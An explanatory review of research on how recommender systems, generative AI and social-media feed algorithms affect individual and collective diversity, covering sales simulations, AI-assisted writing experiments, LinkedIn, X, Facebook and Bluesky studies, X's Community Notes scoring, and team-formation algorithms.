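Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan each learn about their work from a different source, and an algorithm then leads all four to the same two sources. Each person now follows two sources instead of one, but the number of sources followed by the group as a whole has fallen from four to two.

Individual diversity is how varied one person's choices are, and collective diversity is how varied the whole group's combined choices are. Researchers often measure both with the Gini coefficient, which Baten and colleagues used to measure how unevenly followers were spread among sources. To calculate it for a shop, researchers rank the products from least to most popular, work out what share of sales comes from the bottom tenth, the bottom half and so on, and measure how far those shares fall short of an equal split. The coefficient runs from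 0, for an equal split, towards 1, and a higher value means less diversity.

If some products sell equally well and the rest don't sell at all, the coefficient is the share of products that don't sell. In the example, two of the four sources end up with no followers, so the group's coefficient is 0.5.

| Arrangement | Sources per person | Sources in the whole group | Collective Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
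| Everyone follows a different source | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Everyone follows the same two | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Everyone adds a different second source | 2 | 4 | 0 |

In the last arrangement, Ana adds Ben's source, Ben adds Cara's, Cara adds Dan's and Dan adds Ana's. Each person's range still doubles, but the group loses nothing. So broadening what individuals see narrows the group only if the algorithm sends many people to the same sources.

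### Shoppers who discover the same products

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) showed how collaborative filters, which recommend what similar customers have bought, could draw customers away from niche products and towards hits. Many people in the 2000s expected online recommendations to do the opposite.

Their simplest model has two products, such as two songs. Suppose 70% of listeners would choose song A if left alone, the algorithm recommends whichever song is ahead, and listeners accept half of its recommendations. While A is ahead, the chance that the next listener plays it is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.85. While B is ahead, the chance is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A's share therefore settles at either 85% or 35%, depending on which song gets an early lead. If the songs start level, A ends up with 85% of the plays about 73% of the time. The other 27% of the time,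 B ends up with 65% of the plays, even though only 30% of listeners would have chosen it if left alone.

Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers and 50 products. Each customer initially knew mostly mainstream products and a few that suited their own tastes. A recommendation made them aware of a product and temporarily made it more prominent. The basic system recommended whatever was most popular among similar customers. A second system divided that popularity by the product's total sales, so a product with 3 of its 10 sales to similar customers would rank above one with 6 of its 60.

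| Average over 1,000 simulations | No recommendations | Basic system | System that discounts popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Gini | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products each person knew | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each person bought | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

Under both systems, people learned of more products while sales became more concentrated. The basic system led individuals to buy a narrower range of products. The second system led them to buy a wider range, and its effect on the group was small. Its discount did not fully protect collective diversity because neither system could recommend a product that nobody had bought.

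Whether a recommender reduces collective diversity also depends on what it replaces. When Fleder and Hosanagar showed customers a list of the five best sellers instead, the Gini coefficient reached 0.85. A shop that replaced such a list with either recommender would increase collective diversity, even though sales would be more concentrated than with no suggestions.

Lee and Hosanagar tested the prediction on real customers in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017 manuscript, published in a journal in 2019). For two weeks in August 2013, a large North American retailer randomly divided 1,138,238 visitors to its Canadian website into three groups. About a tenth saw products that people had viewed along with the one on the page, another tenth saw products bought along with it, and the rest saw no recommendations.

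Both kinds of recommendation made purchases significantly more concentrated (p < 0.001), and those based on past purchases had the larger effect. Individuals' purchases appeared slightly more varied with recommendations, but this evidence is much weaker because most of the differences were not statistically significant. Only 16,774 visitors bought anything, and most bought a single item, which leaves little variety to measure.

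The pattern was clearer for films, where individual diversity rose and collective diversity fell, both significantly. Customers who saw recommendations based on purchases were more likely to buy from several genres, but they converged on comedy. Its market share was 11 percentage points higher than that of action, the most popular genre in the control group.

In this experiment, sales of niche products rose, but by less than sales of popular products, so niche products' share of the market fell. The Gini coefficient depends only on shares, so it can show a loss of diversity even when every product is reaching more people. For a group that needs someone to know about an unusual option, the number of people who have found it may matter more than its share of attention.

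### As more people follow recommendations

Two weeks is too short to show what happens when an algorithm learns from choices it has already influenced. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated two years of this cycle, using the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers to set up the model. They varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a customer picks from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently. They retrained each recommender on the simulated purchases every month.

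*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of simulations, which added data from the music service Last.fm. The table shows how some of the recommenders affected diversity as the adoption rate rose from 0 to 100%. Similarity is the Jaccard index, which here measures the overlap between two people's chosen items.

| Simulation | Recommender | Individual diversity | Collective diversity | Similarity between people |
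|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | LightGCN | Higher (Gini 11% lower) | 28% lower | 110% higher |
| Amazon, 2025 | NeuMF | Higher (Gini 35% lower) | Almost unchanged | 33% lower |
| Amazon, 2026 | SpectralCF | Little change | Lower (Gini up from 0.71 to 0.95) | More than doubled |
| Last.fm, 2026 | ItemKNN | Much higher | Higher | Slightly lower |

A rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95 is equivalent to going from a market in which sales are split equally among 29% of items to one in which they are split equally among only 5%. In one comparison, coffee, the most popular item, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 80% than at 20%, while every other item shown sold less. Sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%.

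The loss of diversity was not inevitable. In the 2025 simulations, the most accurate recommender, NeuMF, also preserved collective diversity best, while LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items. But these results are not a reliable guide to choosing a recommender. SpectralCF made customers only moderately more alike in 2025, but was among the worst in the 2026 simulations, when the researchers used a different selection of customers from the same data.

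The pattern was much weaker on Last.fm. Collective diversity changed little with most recommenders, and similarity between listeners rose by at most 15%. The most popular music gained almost no new listeners, and its extra plays came mainly from people who already listened to it. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the 366 listeners being spread across 9,254 artists. Any two listeners had little in common to begin with, so the recommenders had fewer shared choices to reinforce.

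The 2026 paper also argues that the gain in individual diversity is temporary. At any fixed adoption rate, people's choices became less evenly spread over the two years. But the trend was similar at every rate, so it is not clear that the recommendations caused it.

The way individual diversity is measured may explain part of the trend. The measure covers only the items a person has already chosen and shows how evenly their choices are spread among them. Someone who has bought coffee nine times and nothing else has a Gini coefficient of 0, the value for maximum diversity. If that person then buys tea once, the coefficient rises to 0.4, which indicates less diversity even though they have now bought two products instead of one. Likewise, the reported gains in individual diversity could mean that people spread their purchases more evenly without buying a wider range of items.

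The simulated customers also explored little when they chose for themselves. Of the items they considered, 40% were generally popular, 40% were their own past favourites and 20% were unfamiliar. If real people explore more, recommendations would broaden their choices less than the simulations suggest.

Recommendations do not always make an individual's choices more varied. Barlacchi and colleagues cite an experiment at the music service Spotify as evidence that recommendations can narrow what a person listens to. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz and colleagues report that the recommendations seemed to affect what people played even in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed.

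All of these studies measure what people buy or listen to, and buying more coffee does not make a group worse at solving problems. The results apply to problem-solving only if people who take in the same things also think alike, which is not always true. Sharing sources did not make people's ideas more alike in the fixed networks of Baten and colleagues' first experiment, and SocialMuse increased the variety of a group's ideas. Studies of what people produce are therefore more direct evidence.

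### When everyone gets ideas from the same AI

A language model that suggests ideas to everyone is like a source that the whole group follows. Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested the effect in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* by letting only some writers see story ideas from a language model before writing. According to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the AI's ideas made individual stories more novel and useful, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI were more similar to one another, because writers stayed close to the model's ideas.

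*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes this as a social dilemma, like the game with the common pot. A writer who turns down the AI's help gets a lower rating and only a tiny share of the benefit from a more varied literature.

Other experiments from the same period found similar effects. The review reports that in the most extreme case, a toy-design task, only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which essays by people added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. Those studies compared people with a model working alone, so they show how repetitive the model was, not how much it influenced its users.

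These experiments used models that are now outdated, but researchers still find the pattern. *One Tool, One Taste?* reports the same trade-off in vibe coding, where people describe the software they want and an AI writes it. *AI and jobs* also reports it in science, where an analysis of 67.9 million research papers found that individual scientists who used AI gained, but the range of what scientists studied collectively narrowed.

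The loss of variety may come more from everyone getting the same AI with the same instructions than from using AI at all. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by instructing a model to write story plots as ten different characters. The researchers checked the resulting 300 plots for variety before showing them to writers. They conclude that the trade-off may result from uniform use of AI and not from a limit of the technology. In the example of Ana and her colleagues, using different characters corresponds to giving each person a different second source.

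### Groups that mix people and AI

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the model gave ideas to separate writers but never received what they wrote. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, let people and the model influence each other. They arranged contributors in grids of 25 positions. In each of 25 rounds, the contributor at each position chose a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. Every grid began with the same short story, about a man named John whose cat was playing with his lost key. One grid had only people, one had only copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one had both. Nobody knew that some of the stories might be by an AI.

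The researchers measured diversity by how little the stories' wording overlapped. The AI-only stories were the most diverse at first but became less so, as the model kept reusing themes such as dreams and the cosmos. The mixed grid started about as diverse as the human-only grid, but its diversity rose by 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1 and was the highest of the three by the end. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while the model tended to discard them, so the mixed grid had both continuity and new material.

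The mixed stories were more varied but not better. A separate group of people rated the stories' creativity on a five-point scale, giving the AI-only stories an average of 3.57, the human-only stories 2.48 and the mixed stories 2.33, although the mixed stories improved over time. Judging by the number of contributors, there was only one grid of each kind, so a few influential early stories could have affected all the later ones. Ruling this out would require repeating the experiment with many grids.

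The word search by Li and colleagues had a correct answer, so it can show whether variety helped. The table gives the average of the best scores in each round, along with the share of guesses in a game that were different words.

| Group | Average best score | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 | 29% |
| Gemini only | 65.3 | 37% |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 | 37% |
| People and Gemini | 87.8 | 58% |

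Other results from the experiment contradict the idea, which the table seems to support, that more variety leads to better results. Combining two models improved on Gemini's score without increasing the share of different words. People who played entire games alone had the highest share of different words, 86%, but did worse than people who could see an earlier player's best guess. Human groups also used a wider range of words than mixed groups but had lower average scores. When Li and colleagues made Gemini's choices more random, its guesses became somewhat more varied but no better.

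A group therefore benefits from some kinds of variety and not others. A random guess differs from the last one but is unlikely to be closer to the target. Someone who searches differently can lead the group out of an area where everyone else is stuck. Variety may also fall because a group is succeeding, since guesses become more alike as players approach the right word.

The results for mixed groups conflict less with Doshi and Hauser's than they seem to. Writers who work separately can produce very different stories, so a shared source of ideas can remove a lot of variety. Shiiku and colleagues gave everyone the same starting story, and people without the model stayed close to it, so the model could add variety. In the word search, mixed groups had less variety than human groups, much as Doshi and Hauser would predict, but the task had a target, and the mixed groups reached high scores sooner.

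The experiments also differ in length. Doshi and Hauser's writers did not build on one another's stories, whereas the mixed grid needed many rounds of exchange to overtake the AI-only grid. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that most research still covers a few fixed arrangements of people, tasks and AI systems. This makes it hard to predict which effect a new tool will have.

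### When the loss of variety matters

Losing variety harms a group's estimates if it makes members' errors more alike. In the terms of the diversity prediction theorem, a shared source can easily reduce diversity by more than it reduces individual error. Suppose all n members are equally accurate, with an expected squared error of v, and have no tendency to guess too high or too low. If the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ (rho), then

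expected collective error = v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose 100 people use separate sources and each has an expected squared error of 400, a typical miss of about 20. If their errors are unrelated, the expected collective error is 400/100 = 4. Then a recommender sends everyone to the same few excellent sources. Each person's expected squared error halves to 200, but the correlation between their errors rises to 0.25. The expected collective error is now 200 × (0.25 + 0.75/100) = 51.5, nearly 13 times as high as before. Adding members hardly helps, because the error can't fall below 50 however large the group becomes.

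Variety also helps when a solution requires parts that different people have developed. Four sources can be paired in six ways, and two sources in only one. But when Ana and her colleagues each follow one source, nobody knows both sources in any pair. If all four people follow the same two sources, they can try only one combination, whereas if each adds a different second source, they can try four between them. A recommender can therefore help people combine ideas, as long as it doesn't recommend the same ones to everyone. Derex and Boyd's partially connected groups did well for a similar reason.

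If a toy company wants novel ideas and asks 100 people for them, but gets versions of the same six, it has wasted most of their time, however good each version is. But a company may want more than novelty. *One Tool, One Taste?* describes a crowdsourcing competition in which people working without AI proposed more novel solutions, while those working with AI proposed more feasible and valuable ones. A company that planned to build only one solution might reasonably prefer the less varied set.

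The loss is more serious if the group can't recover what it has stopped using. Collaborative filters can't recommend something that has no record of use, so an abandoned method may stay hidden even after conditions change and make it the best available. A group can switch more easily if a few people keep working on unpopular options. This is one reason to look at how many people still use an option as well as its share.

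In other cases, losing variety does little harm. Two people who enjoy the same song don't make each other's judgment worse. If a software team has found a safe way to store passwords, it is better off dropping the other methods its members used before, most of which are mistakes. Some choices, such as which file format to use, work better when everyone makes the same one. In Baten and colleagues' second experiment, spreading attention to weak sources made people's ideas more repetitive.

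## What do experiments on working platforms show?

Experiments on working platforms rarely measure whether a group became better at solving problems. Most test only part of the process in which an algorithm changes whom people follow or what they read, this changes what they know, believe or do, and the combined changes make the group's answers better or worse. Studies of LinkedIn, X, Facebook and Bluesky provide evidence about individuals. Studies of X's Community Notes come closest to measuring a group's performance, because its users jointly decide which corrections everyone sees.

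### Weak ties and new jobs on LinkedIn

In experiments in 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied the suggestions that its "People You May Know" feature gave to more than 20 million members. Some versions of the algorithm led people to add more weak ties, meaning contacts with whom they had little in common, and others led to fewer. The 2019 experiments alone created about two billion ties.

A long-standing theory in sociology holds that weak ties are especially useful for finding work, because close friends tend to hear the same news. Researchers analysing the experiments measured tie strength in two ways, using a version of the Jaccard index and how often two people messaged each other. They counted a job as passing along a tie if someone joined a company at least a year after a contact had worked there, and the two had been connected for at least a year.

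People who add many distant contacts may already be looking for work, so comparing them with other members would be misleading. The researchers therefore used only the differences in ties that came from the random assignment. Strong ties seemed more useful before this correction, but the corrected results showed that the chance of a new tie leading to a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, then fell. Contacts who exchanged few messages were the most useful. A recommender that suggests the pairs with the highest Jaccard index would therefore favour the ties that helped least.

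These gains went to individuals and might disappear if everyone received the same advice. Suppose 100 people compete for 10 jobs, so each has a 10% chance. An algorithm gives ten of them better contacts, which raises their chance to 20%. On average they get two of the jobs, leaving eight for the other 90 people, whose chance falls to 8.9%. An experiment comparing the two groups would find that the algorithm more than doubled people's chances, although there were still only 10 jobs. If all 100 received better contacts, each would again have a 10% chance.

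The researchers considered several ways the suggestions shown to one member might affect another member's activity and connections on LinkedIn, but not competition for the same vacancy. Better contacts could still help the whole group if employers filled jobs sooner or found more suitable people. LinkedIn could test this by giving different algorithms to whole cities or industries and comparing total employment, wages or output.

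### How X's feed changes whom people follow

Changing a feed can also change a network. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared two feeds that X let its users choose between in 2023. The "For you" feed used an algorithm, while the "Following" feed showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study.

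About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, so the study contained two experiments, one that turned the algorithm off for these users and one that turned it on for the rest.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Effect of turning it on | Effect of turning it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
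| Average share of policy priorities matching those of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

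Turning the algorithm on had statistically significant effects, but turning it off did not. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

The algorithm changed what people saw in ways that fit these results. News organizations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and conservative posts gained more than liberal ones.

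Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm shows someone an activist's posts, and the person follows the account. The activist's posts then appear in the chronological feed too, so turning off the algorithm does not remove them. Feed ranking thus leads to rewiring, because it changes whom people follow. At the end of the study, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

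The evidence for this explanation comes from small samples. The researchers could see whom 2,387 participants followed, but only about 560 of them had started on the chronological feed. The 3.7-point difference in the table amounts to about ten people. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react to an algorithm differently from other users. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics did not change the results, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality.

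Most of these questions have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether X's users became better or worse informed. But the algorithm moved opinions in a consistent direction. If a feed did the same to estimates of a fact, people would err in the same direction, and adding more people would not correct the error.

### What the 2020 Facebook experiments could detect

Academics working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In one, they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Participants saw different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

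The results from X suggest that the Facebook researchers could have missed an earlier effect, because turning off an algorithm that people have used for years does not reveal how it influenced whom they chose to follow. Turning off X's algorithm also had no effect on opinions, and if Gauthier and colleagues had tested only that, they would have reached the same conclusion as the Facebook researchers. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether Facebook's algorithm had shaped its users' networks in this way. It may have had less influence there if people mostly connect with friends and relatives.

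Another of the experiments did affect what people knew. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Those users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and became less knowledgeable about the news. Their political attitudes and polarization did not change significantly. For collective intelligence, the loss of knowledge matters more than the fact that opinions stayed much the same. A group may cope if its members miss different stories, but the experiment did not test this because the researchers scored each person separately.

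*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some of its five algorithms promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and another added news from reliable sources. Together, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but they had no detectable effect on news knowledge.

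The main analysis combined all five algorithms, only one of which aimed to increase knowledge, so it could have missed a knowledge gain from that one. The final survey also received only 3,739 responses. Still, these algorithms changed polarization without detectably changing knowledge, whereas removing reshared posts changed knowledge without detectably changing polarization.

### A quieter feed on Bluesky

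Members of a group also need to know what the others consider acceptable. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feeds distort that knowledge. The researchers used Bluesky because it lets outsiders build feeds for its users. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, participants used a chronological feed, a feed ranked by expected engagement, or a "diversified" feed. Of the 2,000 people recruited, 1,475 completed the study.

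The diversified feed made very frequent posters less prominent, which reduced the influence of a small number of extreme users. It also reduced exposure to toxic and political posts compared with the engagement-based feed. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady attributes this to giving users a more equal voice. But according to Northwestern University, the algorithm also directly lowered the ranking of toxic posts, so some of the reduction was by design.

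The algorithm was also meant to promote constructive posts, but people with the diversified feed saw slightly fewer of them than people with the engagement-based feed. Brady and colleagues suggest two reasons. About a tenth of the posts that their software classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which engagement-based ranking favours. The most frequent posters wrote more constructive posts on average, as well as more toxic ones, so limiting their influence removed some constructive posts from the feed.

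The diversified feed did not give people a more accurate idea of what others were posting. According to the supplement to Brady and colleagues' study, users of the diversified and engagement-based feeds did not differ significantly in how common they thought toxic, political, partisan or emotional posts were. Before the election, users of the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic political posts by about 30 percentage points.

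The feeds did affect how acceptable participants thought other people found toxic posts. Participants rated this on a scale from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared these ratings with what participants themselves found acceptable. Users of the engagement-based feed underestimated others' tolerance of toxic posts, and their ratings were about 5 points lower than those of chronological feed users. Users of the diversified feed gave ratings about 3 points higher than users of the engagement-based feed, but this difference was statistically significant only before the election.

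Brady suggests that toxic posts attract angry replies, which lead people to overestimate how much others object to those posts. Giving people an accurate picture of the group's norms might not improve the discussion, because they would learn that others object less than they had thought.

Brady and colleagues found no significant effect on what people posted, liked or shared. The estimates were imprecise because participants rarely engaged with divisive posts. For most kinds of content, they could rule out only very large changes, such as falls of more than 50–70% or increases of more than 100–175%.

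After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed. This is encouraging for platforms that fear losing users, but the study required everyone to log in twice a day, so it can't show whether people would have stayed if they had been free to leave.

### How Community Notes chooses a correction

On X, volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Unlike the bridging-based feed that Burton and colleagues tested, this system requires approval to be strong as well as balanced.

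Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the main part of the algorithm. It predicts each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The algorithm learns the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's viewpoint, fₙ, from patterns in the ratings. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side. iₙ measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their side. A note generally needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several other checks.

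For example, suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1, 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for all 100. Two notes each receive 80 helpful ratings and 20 unhelpful ones.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with one side | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Popular with both sides | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0.5 | 0 |

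A simple vote would treat the notes as equal, but only the second has a high enough iₙ. The algorithm also lowers the score when there are few ratings, much as if nine more people had rated the note and found nothing special about it. With 100 ratings, the second note's score falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 100/109, or about 0.46, so it still qualifies. With 20 equally favourable ratings, it would score about 0.34 and not qualify yet. It would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

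This algorithm, like Hardy and colleagues' resampling method, can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. It may also never display an accurate note that one side rejects.

### Accurate notes that arrive late

The notes that X displays seem to be accurate, at least on Covid-19 vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on that topic entirely accurate. The paper also cites evidence that reposts of a misleading post fall by 46% after a note appears.

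But Laprevotte cites a study that found that introducing the system to more X users had only a limited effect on total engagement with misleading posts. One reason is that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Historically, about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time a note became visible. If a note cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of the total.

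Most proposed notes are not displayed, which further reduces the effect. Of the 857,256 notes that people and AI systems proposed between November 2025 and August 2026, X displayed 91,670, or about 11%. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found a similar share, 10%, in data up to July 2024, and 30% of those notes later disappeared as more ratings came in. Meta, which uses a related system, displayed 6% of proposed notes. Small communities may not have enough raters to reach agreement. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison of languages on X, found that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had none that reached helpful status.

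A low display rate is not always a failure, because some notes are wrong or unnecessary. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. When Grok judged a post true, notes disputing it were less likely to be displayed than notes on posts Grok judged false. This suggests that raters filter out some mistaken corrections. But few posts of either kind had a displayed note.

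Many good notes may simply receive too few ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had failed only the test for iₙ and estimated that a third would have passed it with more ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in this third, 44% received no further ratings from eligible raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes displaying a note when its support is at least as strong as that of five or more notes X has already displayed, and its opposition is no stronger than theirs. The rule makes this comparison separately for raters on each side and includes safeguards against notes with weak evidence. Applied to past data, it would have added 35,945 notes. Notes that X's system also displayed would typically have appeared about an hour sooner.

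A random sample of users rated the additional notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for X's displayed notes. The faster rule would also make it easier to promote a bad note. In a simulated attack, five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes displayed, up from 4.0%.

X has instead tried to increase the supply of notes. Since September 2025, it has let AI systems write them, while people still decide which ones to display. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that the number of notes displayed each day has since risen by 86%. AI writers may not account for all of this increase. Laprevotte notes that in November 2025, X also introduced a second scoring model that can display notes with fewer ratings.

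In June 2026, one AI writer built by the Community Notes team produced 52% of the displayed notes while using only 22% of the ratings. It saves raters' time by deleting notes that seem likely to fail based on early ratings. On 42% of posts with a displayed note, only AI systems had proposed one. AI may have covered posts people would have missed, or people may have seen an AI note and decided not to write their own.

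The AI writer adds information to the group, as the chatbot in the earlier belief experiment did, but it also means that more of the notes come from a single source. If it gets a topic wrong, it may repeat the same mistake on many posts, and the system then depends on raters to notice. A useful measure would be how many misleading posts receive an accurate note early enough to matter, since the number of displayed notes could rise without improving this much.

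### Algorithms that form teams

Algorithms can also assign people to teams. Two recent studies of team formation measured how well the algorithms met their targets, but not how well the teams worked. Testing an algorithm's value should be easier with teams than on a social network, because each team produces something that researchers can score.

*Two-Phase Simulated Annealing for Equitable Team Formation* (2026) describes an algorithm used with two groups of 119 engineering students. The algorithm first put together students who had asked to work with each other, then combined these small units into teams with similar average grades. About 80% of the students who made valid requests got a teammate they had requested. Average grades varied between teams about a quarter to a third as much as they would under random assignment. The study did not measure whether the teams did better work.

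*TeamUp* (2026) matched students with projects as well as teammates, but it was tested only on simulated data, so how real teams would perform is unknown. It placed 83% of the simulated students on projects close to their level of experience, compared with 34% under random assignment.

A field test would need to compare all the teams formed by an algorithm with all those formed another way. Looking only at teams that gained a strong member would miss the teams that lost one, which is also the problem with the LinkedIn results. Balancing grades across teams might help the weakest teams and hold back the strongest, leaving the average unchanged. That could be good for a course in which every student needs to learn, but bad for a company that will use only the best design.
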